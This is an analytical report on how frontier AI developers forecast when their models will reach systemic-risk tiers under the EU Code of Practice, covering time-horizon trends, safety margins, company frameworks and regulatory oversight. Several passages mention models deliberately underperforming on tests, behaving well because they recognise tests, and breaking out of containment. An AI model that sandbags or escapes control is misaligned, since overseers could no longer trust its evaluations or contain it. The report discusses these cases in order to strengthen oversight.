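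A reference model must either have passed the full risk assessment and had its Model Report submitted to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Safety and Security chapter appeared in July 2025. The signatory must also know enough about the model, including its architecture, behaviour and safeguards. The chapter, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, treats this requirement as met for a company's own models. For another company's model, the signatory needs all the information required for a full assessment, including the parameters, so it usually can't use a rival's closed model as its reference.

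The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The signatory does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the harm could come about.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of general capability and of the capabilities relevant to the risk, within a negligible margin of error. The signatory may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
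- The signatory knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk is materially higher.

These conditions don't include parameters or training compute, so a larger model could qualify if it scores no higher than the reference model, and a smaller one might fail to if better training has raised its scores. Under the third condition, behaviour can only count against a model. A new model that matches the reference model's scores may lose the status if it refuses fewer dangerous requests. But refusing more of them doesn't qualify a model for the status in cyber offence if it scores clearly higher on hacking.

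The rule is most useful for smaller versions of a model that the company has already assessed. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku (Anthropic's large, medium and small models) together. Once the company has shown that Opus is safe, it can use Opus as the reference for Sonnet if Sonnet has similar safeguards and meets the other conditions.

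A company whose model has this status does not have to bring in independent external evaluators for the risk in question. According to the Future of Life Institute's overview, it also does not have to publish summaries of the safety framework and Model Report for that model. If the reference model later loses its own status, the company has six months to find another reference model or complete the assessments it skipped.

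The comparison therefore depends on whether the quick benchmarks can detect a real increase in capability. Suppose both models score around 50% on a test with 200 questions. Chance could easily produce a gap of up to ten points, so equal scores could hide a substantial improvement. A model that recognises the test and deliberately underperforms would also look as safe as its predecessor. The Code requires a sufficiently wide safety margin for measurement errors, so a company with such a small test should either run a larger one or treat a near tie as a sign that the new model may be more capable.

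## How does a forecast become a date and a safety margin?

When a new model is clearly more capable than the last, its developer needs to know how far away the next systemic risk tier is. Measure 1.1 of the Code of Practice calls for an estimated date for reaching it, and Measure 4.1 calls for a safety margin. The developer mainly wants to know whether it can finish the next tier's safeguards before one of its models needs them. A rough forecast is often enough for that, although nobody can predict the date to the month.

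The Code leaves the method to the company. One workable method has six steps:

1. Define the tier by something a test can measure, such as the length of hacking task that a model completes half the time.
2. Choose a measure that rises with this ability and still has room to rise.
3. Extend the recent trend to the level where the tier begins.
4. Widen the range of dates to allow for errors in the measure, the trend and the assumptions.
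5. Subtract the time needed to build and test the safeguards, which gives the latest safe date to start.
6. Write down in advance what would force a new forecast.

### Defining the tier

The best-known time horizons come from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a tracker kept by an American nonprofit that tests AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly this form:

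p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and s sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose s is 0.8 and the horizon is 16 hours. The model then has an 80% chance of success on tasks of about 2.8 hours. A tier that begins when a model completes 64-hour tasks 50% of the time is two doublings away, but a tier that requires 80% success on those tasks is 4.5 doublings away. At four months per doubling, requiring 80% instead of 50% delays the date by ten months. For cyberattacks, 50% is probably the better threshold, because an attacker can often try again.

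A horizon also averages over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The definition of a tier should therefore specify the kind of task as well as its length.

A tier can be measurable in principle but too fine for the available measure. Anthropic has a threshold for AI doubling the pace of its progress, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, believes the company has already crossed it. In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR calculated from the private version of that report that one leading indicator implied a factor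 of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

No existing test can distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a company should act when the upper end of its estimate reaches the threshold, without waiting for the central value to get there.

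### Forecasting from inputs

A developer can base a forecast on the compute and algorithms that go into a model. If compute grows 5× a year and algorithms become 3× as efficient, effective compute grows 15× a year, doubling about every three months. A company that tests its models at every doubling would then test about four times a year. If compute grows only 2× a year, effective compute grows 6× a year and doubles about every 4.6 months.

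To translate effective compute into a tier, the company has to know how ability has responded to effective compute. Suppose effective compute has grown 15× a year while the horizon has doubled three times a year. Each doubling then came with about 2.5 times as much effective compute (the cube root of 15), so two doublings would need about 6 times as much.

If the company's last model had a 16-hour horizon, and its next run will use three times the compute and benefit from six months of better methods, effective compute will rise about 5.2×. The forecast horizon is then about 57 hours, which is so close to the tier's 64-hour threshold that the company should prepare as if the model will reach it.

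The main advantage of this approach is that it works before training begins. But outsiders rarely know a rival's inputs, and estimates of algorithmic progress differ greatly. The link between effective compute and ability can also change, as it did when reasoning methods made post-training more productive.

### Forecasting from results

The alternative is to extend the trend in test results, which already reflects compute, algorithms and post-training together. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, but it later corrected a mistake that had affected its measurements.

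In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites The Information for a doubling time of about 3.6 months and a horizon of about one work week for recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

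These newest figures need some caution. The original tasks took people up to 16 hours, and since May 2026 METR's tracker has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite then in use. The November update adds much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but their lengths are estimates. Timing people on long tasks is expensive, since two attempts at each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would need 3,200 hours of expert work.

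Changing the test tasks can also make a model's ability appear to change. When METR changed its suite in January, it re-estimated 14 of the 33 models, and most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals. A company that changes its own tests should also re-estimate earlier models, or it may attribute a higher score to a better model when the new test is only easier.

Epoch AI's capabilities index has no 16-hour limit, because it combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen about 15 points a year since April 2024. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 15 points a year, that gives one doubling every four months. The index is convenient for comparing companies, but a model could gain five points without getting any better at hacking.

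AISI's trend in cyber time horizons is the closest match for a cyber tier. The trend was 60% steeper at the larger token budget, so a doubling time of seven months at the smaller budget would be about 4.4 months at the larger one.

For other risks, an assessor may be able to reuse the time horizon's growth rate but not its level. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared several kinds of task, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

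A company can reasonably use inputs to forecast its own next model and results to forecast the industry. If the two forecasts disagree by more than a few months, it should find out why before it relies on either.

### From 16 hours to 64

Suppose a company's best model has a 16-hour horizon on realistic network attacks, and its next tier begins at 64 hours. Reaching that tier takes two doublings, which would take six months if the horizon doubles every three months, eight months if it doubles every four, and fourteen months if it doubles every seven.

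The company estimates that the safeguards for the higher tier will take nine months. It needs better protection against theft, customer identity checks, and monitoring that can detect an attack spread over many accounts. If the horizon doubles every three months, the company should have started three months ago. If it doubles every four months, the company should have started last month. If it doubles every seven months, the company can wait up to five months before starting.

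Starting now is clearly the better choice, even for someone who thinks the seven-month doubling time is most likely, because one possible mistake is much worse than the other. If the company starts now and progress is slow, it finishes five months early and has spent some money sooner than necessary. If it waits five months and progress is fast, it has a model in the higher tier eight months before the safeguards are ready.

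Even if the company starts now, the safeguards would arrive three months late if the horizon doubles every three months, and one month late if it doubles every four. The company needs a plan for that gap. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory that can reasonably foresee its risks soon becoming unacceptable must take appropriate measures before proceeding. The company could delay the release, restrict the model to customers it has checked, or slow the training of the next model.

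The company also has to be able to measure when a model reaches the tier. A test suite that becomes unreliable at 16 hours can't show whether a model has reached 64 hours, so the company should start building longer tasks when it starts building the safeguards.

### Errors that come together

METR's horizons and Epoch AI's index both point to a doubling time of around four months, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because both rely heavily on tasks that a program can check. Epoch AI notes that the three measures on which it found faster progress are concentrated in programming and mathematics, and that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check. A forecast that uses the five-point rule also partly repeats METR's trend, because the rule comes from the models METR tested. Many forecasters depend on that trend too. According to Transformer's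 *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

Averaging three measures with errors of equal size would reduce the error by 42% if the errors were independent, but by only 7% if the correlation between them were 0.8.

Errors in different parts of an assessment can also share a cause. An unexpected improvement in training methods would bring the company's own tier closer, help its rivals catch up and give attackers better open-weight models, all in the same few months. A company that allows for each of these separately, assuming the others will go as planned, will have too small a margin.

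Counting algorithmic progress twice causes the opposite error. A horizon that doubles every four months grows 8× a year, and this growth already includes better algorithms. An analyst who multiplies it by another 3× for algorithms gets 24× a year, or a doubling time of 2.6 months. The analyst would then predict that the horizon will reach the 64-hour tier in about five months instead of eight. The 3× factor belongs only in a forecast that starts from physical compute.

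The largest dispute is over whether benchmark horizons reflect real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate on the company's own research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. These agents could therefore do a few hours of real research work about half the time, while METR's figure for recent models was about a week.

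Naam calculates that at an 80% success rate, horizons derived from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, and argues that the gap is growing. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months if each doubling takes four months. METR also found limits on tasks that require judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

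This is a good reason not to read "64 hours" as 64 hours of any expert's job. But it would be risky to add 20 months to a cyber forecast, because attackers get much the same clear feedback as in the benchmarks and can choose targets that suit the model. The company could run the model on a full copy of a real network, then use the result to correct the level of the forecast.

### When AI speeds up AI research

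Extending a trend line assumes that progress will continue at its recent pace, but that assumption may fail if AI speeds up research. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewing its staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

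Progress on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index was 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance.

The estimate is less certain than the headline suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

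This feedback matters more the further ahead the forecast extends. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, two doublings take 7.6 months instead of 8, but ten take 26 months instead of 40. The commentator Zvi notes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small differences in acceleration can lead to very different dates. Zvi puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, while the AI Futures Project puts it higher.

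An assessor whose next tier is two doublings away can set most of that argument aside. A sudden change of pace is the more urgent possibility. If progress became twice as fast as the four-month trend, the horizon would double every two months and the model would reach 64 hours in four months. The company should include such a case, but it should check how much speed-up its trend already includes. A doubling time fitted only to models from 2026 probably includes some of the speed-up that METR found, so doubling the pace again would count part of it twice.

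### Pauses

A trend line also can't account for a decision to stop. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump disagreed. METR, which was at Anthropic until late October, still found the company progressing at about twice its earlier pace.

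If every developer paused for two months, the dates in the example would move to eight, ten and sixteen months. A nine-month safeguard project that started today would still finish a month late in the fastest case. A longer pause would help more, but a company can't rely on its rivals to agree to one or keep to it. A sound plan can include holding back the company's own model until the safeguards are ready, because that pause is one it can count on.

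Pauses also make public trends harder to interpret. If a company finishes a model but doesn't release it, a chart based on release dates shows a flat stretch while the company's models keep improving. METR's estimate of the acceleration was higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic had published because METR included unreleased models. A forecaster who sees a flat stretch should find out whether companies have stopped training models or only stopped releasing them.

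### How have earlier forecasts fared?

METR's 2025 paper put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model, released that April, at about 110 minutes. GPT-6 Astra, released about 17 months later, has a reported horizon of about 40 hours, or one work week. The long-run trend, one doubling every seven months, would have raised the best horizon to about 10 hours in that time, and the faster trend, one doubling every four months, to about 35 hours. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between, but the long-run trend's forecast was about four times too low, while the faster trend's was close.

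Experts have also been too cautious. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave it 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives a newer example. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

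Assessments of *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, differ depending on what they measure. Zvi thinks the speed-up that Anthropic gets from AI is several months ahead of the scenario. Naam finds that the scenario overestimates by a factor of more than 100 the length of real research tasks that AI can complete, though its authors had warned of a gap between benchmarks and real work. Zvi and Naam can both be right, since models may speed up their developers' work long before they can complete long projects alone. Anyone who wants to learn from a forecast should therefore decide in advance how to grade it.

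Statistical intervals may also be skewed in the wrong direction. Pimpale and colleagues gave an interval for their cybersecurity benchmark that ran from 8 months before the central date to 28 months after it. Their method left more room for delays than for early arrival, although in all the misses described above on test results and research speed, progress was faster than forecast. A company that sets a safety margin should give early arrival at least as much attention as delay.

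### Sizing the margin

A company can turn its uncertainty into a level of ability at which it must begin work on the next tier's safeguards:

start level = T / (m × 2^((L + I)/d))

- T is the level at which the tier begins.
- m is the factor by which a test might understate the model's ability, for example because of poor elicitation.
- L is the lead time for the safeguards.
- I is the longest gap between tests, since the model may pass the start level just after one of them.
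- d is the doubling time.

The table uses the 64-hour tier and the nine-month lead time. The last column assumes that a test might understate the horizon by half and that the company tests every three months.

| Doubling time | Start level with perfect, continuous testing | Start level with both allowances |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| 4 months | 13 hours | 4 hours |
| 7 months | 26 hours | 10 hours |

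A company can act on these forecasts even though they are uncertain. The doubling times differ by more than a factor of two, the measure has limits, and nobody knows how AI will affect the speed of research. But the model in the example, at 16 hours, has passed every start level in the last column, so the company should begin now whichever doubling time is right. A company that refuses to forecast and waits until a test shows 64 hours is in effect assuming that it can build the safeguards instantly.

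The objection is stronger for a company whose model is at 3 hours. That company should start now if the horizon doubles every three months, but could wait about a year if it doubles every seven. Starting very early also risks wasting work, because attackers' methods may change before anyone needs the safeguards. The company can often gain more by shortening the lead time than by improving the forecast. If it prepared designs and suppliers in advance and cut the lead time from nine months to four, the start level at a three-month doubling time would rise from 2 hours to about 6.

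Testing takes time too. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a time horizon. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by an industry body, says that tests of specific dangerous skills can take a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if the results are worrying. Some developers put in place safeguards sufficient for any plausible result, and finish the detailed tests during a limited release.

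### When to revise the forecast

The company can use the same calculation to decide when to revise its plan. If its next model arrives in four months, the model's horizon should be about 24 hours at the slowest doubling time, 32 at the middle one and 40 at the fastest. A result clearly above 40 hours would mean that progress is faster than in any case the company planned for, so the company should bring the date forward and consider holding the model back. A test that could be wrong by a factor of two can't distinguish 24 hours from 40, so the company would need more tasks, or results from several models, before relaxing its precautions.

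A surprisingly low result also needs checking. The Frontier Model Forum warns that it may come from a faulty test or a model deliberately underperforming. Other events, such as a new architecture, a much larger inference budget, a rival's open-weight release or the end of a pause, should prompt a new forecast before the next result arrives.

Under the Code, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, signatories should use best efforts to collect information for their timeline estimates after a model is on the market. They must also update the Model Reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. At a doubling time of three months, the model in the example could advance all the way to its next tier between two such updates.

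## What do developers and regulators do about these forecasts today?

To plan as the previous section suggests, a company needs a defined tier, a growth rate, a lead time for safeguards and an allowance for faulty tests. Large developers now publish frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models, but outsiders can rarely find all four in any one framework. Signatories of the Code of Practice must also give the AI Office an estimated date for reaching their next tier. In March 2026 the Office proposed pooling such forecasts across companies, but it doesn't seem to have announced a decision since.

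### The compute triggers that companies dropped

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI.

The early frameworks tied new tests to effective compute. The table shows how often each rule would have required a test at the two growth rates used in the previous section.

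| Framework | Growth in effective compute before a new test | Interval at 15× a year | Interval at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2× | 3.1 months | 4.6 months |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4× | 6.1 months | 9.3 months |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6× | 7.9 months | 12 months |

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned to test every three months for progress in fine-tuning. At these rates, a three-month test would usually have come due before the multiples were reached, so the multiples mattered mainly when a company started a much larger training run.

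All three companies have dropped these rules, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in early 2025 and Anthropic in February 2026. One good reason to drop them is that nobody can measure effective compute precisely. Suppose a new model uses twice the physical compute of one tested a year earlier. If algorithms became 1.57 times as efficient in that year, effective compute grew 3.1×, and a rule that requires testing after fourfold growth doesn't yet apply. If they became three times as efficient, it grew 6×, and the test is overdue. Still, the old rules committed a company in advance to testing at a certain point, even if its managers saw no reason to.

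### What the companies use now

The table gives the version of each framework that this comparison uses.

| Company | What an assessment depends on |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026) | Regular Risk Reports, for which version 3.0 of the RSP set an interval of three to six months |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | A new frontier model, a much more capable agent, or a significant change in how people can use a model |
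| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | "Early warning" tests with alert thresholds below the dangerous level |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | Benchmarks during pre-training, after it and before release, with deeper tests for models that do well |
| Amazon (February 2025) | Tests during training, before release and before major updates |
| xAI (August 2025) | Benchmark limits, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests |
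| Meta (February 2025) | Whether a model would give unique help in carrying out a defined catastrophic scenario |

None of the six frameworks from 2025 gives a date by which its company expects to reach a higher tier, and outside trends play only a small part in them. Google DeepMind's comes closest to using a forecast, since it lets the company test more often or lower an alert threshold if progress becomes too fast for its safety buffer. OpenAI builds a growth rate into its highest threshold for AI self-improvement, which is a model that can produce a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep that up for several months.

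Companies have mostly dealt with uncertainty by being cautious about particular models. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) notes that the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think each decided that their model might have reached a threshold for biological weapons and added safeguards without waiting for proof. This is sensible when a test can't settle the question, but it only works if the safeguards are ready in time, so a company also needs to estimate when its models might reach the threshold.

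Developers have also changed which risks their frameworks cover. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a separate risk category in April 2025, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation that September. The Code of Practice requires signatories to examine manipulation, so a company's public framework may not cover everything the company has promised the EU. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reports that OpenAI has since explained how its safety work fits the Code.

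Mistral AI has signed the Code too. If it has a model with systemic risk, it must give the AI Office a Framework with tiers and estimates of when it will reach them. The Code requires a public summary only as far as one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so the public may never see those estimates. Meta has published a framework but has not signed the Code, so it has not committed under the Code to estimate when it will reach a tier.

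### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, is the largest change to any of these documents. Anthropic said it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The new policy separates recommendations for the industry from Anthropic's own plans. It also introduces Risk Reports, which assess the company's models, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals for its safeguards.

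Anthropic gave up its commitment to unilaterally slow down or stop if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays criticism of this by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. Calvin also objects that Anthropic created a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules for models used inside the company. The lack of such rules matters for forecasts because a model can reach a dangerous tier months before its release. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi adds that giving up the commitment broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

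GovAI is more forgiving. It thinks being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow in practice, and that the net effect depends on how Anthropic applies the policy and how other companies respond. A promise to stop would have been the strongest safeguard if AI advanced faster than forecast, but only if Anthropic had kept it under competitive pressure.

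Later versions added some outside control. An April 2026 change lets Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, request an external review of a Risk Report and requires the Trust to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's record of changes. The latest version covered here, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July.

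Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good reasons to change a threshold, but doing so makes old forecasts hard to grade. Suppose a company predicted in February that it would reach a threshold in October, then redefined that threshold in July. Nobody can tell in October whether the prediction was right unless the company keeps measuring against the old definition.

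The August report expresses much of its uncertainty in words. For example, it calls severe hidden misalignment (harmful goals or habits that affect a model's behaviour widely) "very unlikely". It gives four arguments for this, two supporting only "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate arguments can together make a strong case if they are independent, but the case is much weaker if one fact, such as a model behaving well because it recognises tests, could undermine several of them. The report lists test recognition among its limitations, along with the possibility that capabilities and propensities change suddenly with scale.

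Anthropic does publish target dates for safeguards. In February 2026 it aimed to have an automated method for finding jailbreaks by 1 January 2027. The method had to match or beat everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it would meet this goal. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goal as completed on 6 October, after about seven and a half months instead of the planned ten and a half.

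This is useful evidence about lead times, which forecasters usually have to guess. Anthropic finished this one safeguard early, but a time horizon that doubles every four months would still have nearly quadrupled during the work. Ideally, a company would publish the expected date of the next tier beside the target date of each safeguard that tier requires, so outsiders could see whether the safeguards were due in time.

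### METR's example framework

METR has written a framework for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the Code of Practice, and anyone may copy it. In the November 2025 version, METR warns that it doesn't consider the framework state-of-the-art or sufficient to make risks acceptable, and that it wouldn't recommend the framework if regulation didn't require one.

The example keeps the compute trigger that the large companies have dropped. The developer runs lighter, possibly automated tests at every doubling of effective compute. It also runs them:

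- after each phase of post-training;
- before more teams get access to the model;
- before the model gets new tools or other abilities;
- before the model runs significant operations inside the company;
- when the model shows new abilities on benchmarks.

These other triggers make up for much of the weakness of effective compute as a measure. A company that underestimates algorithmic progress will be late to notice that effective compute has doubled, but it will still test after post-training, where many recent gains have come from. METR's August 2025 version introduced the list of triggers with "such as", while its November version uses "including", which makes the doubling trigger harder to leave out. METR leaves a space for the company to justify its choice of triggers.

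The company does a full assessment before release and whenever something material changes. The November version adds an assessment at least every six months for the most capable models on the market. The company can skip this six-monthly assessment if the model hasn't changed since its last report to the AI Office, if a more capable model will be out within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every risk.

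METR provides a form for forecasting when a company will reach higher tiers of each risk. The company enters the probability of exceeding its highest tier so far within a certain number of months, the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of its estimate, and its justification, assumptions and sources of uncertainty. METR left all the numbers blank. In the previous section's example, where two doublings take six, eight or fourteen months, a company might enter 5, 8 and 16 months for the three percentiles, meaning it expects a 10% chance of reaching the tier within five months. If its safeguards take nine months to put in place, anyone reading the form could see that they would more likely than not be late.

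The form's usefulness depends on the tier it refers to. METR's example tier for cyber offence begins when a model solves half of the hacking challenges that take a median expert eight hours. Its tier for AI research begins at machine learning projects of the same length, or when the model more than doubles researchers' speed. The cyber tier is probably out of date, because AISI put the 80% time horizon of leading models at about 14 hours when they could use 50 million tokens. A company that copied the example in 2025 would therefore need to define a new tier now, since at least one must be above its models' current level. METR left the tier for harmful manipulation blank, so a company would have to define one before estimating when its models will reach it.

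METR doesn't suggest a size for the safety margin either, though it says a company could base its allowance for weak elicitation on past experience.

### The proposal to pool forecasts

The AI Office chairs the Signatory Taskforce, where it discusses how to apply the Code with the companies that have signed it. At the third meeting, on 27 March 2026, the Office proposed that signatories answer a set of questions about future risks twice a year. It would pool the answers and remove the companies' names. The companies asked how often they would have to answer and how the exercise would relate to compliance with the Code.

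Measure 1.1 already requires companies to estimate when they will exceed their highest tier, although Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* says the proposal would require this. The new parts of the proposal are the shared questions and the pooled answers.

There has been no public sign of a decision since then. The Taskforce met again on 17 July, but CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) lists other topics, including how to monitor models after release. The European Commission's page on the Code describes the Taskforce but doesn't mention pooled forecasts. The Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) doesn't mention them either, although the Board, which brings together the member states, reviewed AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research on 18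 November. For now, companies should assume they still have to make and defend their own estimates.

The July meeting did address the related question of whether a company may relax its safeguards because a rival has released a dangerous model. Some frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses that allow this. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it under several conditions, including that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The AI Office said companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026), it also expects strict evidence and procedures. These limits matter for forecasting because without them, a company could justify weaker safeguards today by predicting that a competitor will soon release something worse.

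### What a pooled forecast could and couldn't tell the AI Office

Companies have the best information about their next models because they know how much compute they have reserved, which experiments worked and what their unreleased models can do. But they also have reasons to skew their forecasts. Predicting that a capability is far off postpones expensive safeguards and attracts less attention from regulators, while predicting that it will arrive soon can impress investors and recruits, or support a case for rules that would burden rivals more.

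A regulator can encourage honesty by scoring past forecasts. One common method takes the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a company privately believes it has a 60% chance of reaching its next tier within six months. Its expected score is 0.24 if it reports 60%, and 0.49 if it reports 10% to avoid attention.

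But the AI Office can score a company only if it knows which answers that company gave. It would therefore have to keep the names in its own records and remove them only from the published results. Scoring would also be slow, because four risks and two rounds a year give each company only eight answers a year to check. Companies also partly control the outcome, since one that predicted a late date could make the prediction look right by testing its model poorly.

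The average may also be the wrong figure to publish. Suppose six companies expect to reach a certain cyber tier in 4, 12, 12, 14, 16 and 20 months. The mean and median are both 13 months, but the public could face the new danger in four. The AI Office would need to know the earliest date and which company gave it. Publishing the full range would help other companies prepare, though with so few participants they might guess who gave the lowest answer.

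Pooling also removes little error if companies make the same mistakes, as they may when they all start from METR's trend. Publishing the average could make this worse, because a company might copy the spring average into its own autumn estimate, which would then look like independent confirmation.

The AI Office could limit this by collecting each new round before it publishes the last one, and by asking for reasons as well as dates. The reasons would show, for example, if eight companies rely on the same benchmark. It could also ask about inputs, such as growth in compute, so that its staff could make a separate forecast. Asking twice a year is reasonable, but a company should have to update its answer sooner if a new model beats its forecast by a wide margin.

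The questions would need common definitions too. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that companies' biological risk evaluations are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. If one company's "tier 3" means helping a novice and another's means helping an expert, averaging their forecast dates is meaningless. The AI Office would do better to ask every company about the same concrete ability, even if that ability doesn't match any company's tiers.

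This work takes skill, and the independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter have called for a foresight unit within the AI Office. The unit could write the forecasting questions, score the forecasts and challenge companies whose estimates look implausible. Without it, the Office would depend on the companies it supervises for estimates of how soon the risks will arrive.

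### Who gets to check?

The AI Office receives full Model Reports, but the public usually sees summaries or redacted versions. Anthropic also redacts its public Roadmap, though its full-time staff, its board and the Trust can read the full text. It says it does this partly to protect intellectual property and partly to avoid telling attackers about its defences. These are fair reasons to withhold details of a filter, but weaker reasons to withhold a date. An attacker would learn almost nothing from "We expect to reach this tier in 5 to 16 months", though a competitor might learn something about the company's progress.

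Redactions in the public version of Anthropic's August report hid how close the company was to its threshold. METR had access to the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97, against a threshold of 2. Outsiders learned this only because METR published its review.

A company can also be wrong about itself without intending to mislead. In the same report, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, and it downgraded its own February verdict (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). If a company can fail to notice that a safeguard is off, someone outside the company should also check its estimate of when the next one will be ready.

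Enforcement has so far concentrated on incidents and security practices. *AI Round-Up* (Wright, 2026) reports that the AI Office's first formal requests were about security practices. Independent scientists who advise the Office contributed to its later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken out of containment, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

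The Office can use such questions to identify a bad forecast after the event. For example, if a company expected its models to be unable to escape for another year and one escapes before then, the company's date was wrong, and the Office can ask which other dates rested on the same reasoning.

Officials would learn more if outside testers could work with a company's internal data before anything goes wrong, as METR did at Anthropic in October. The AI Office has begun to explore this, inviting experts to a workshop on "embedded evaluations" through the European Commission's *Call for participants*. An embedded evaluator could compare a company's forecast with results from models that outsiders don't yet know about.
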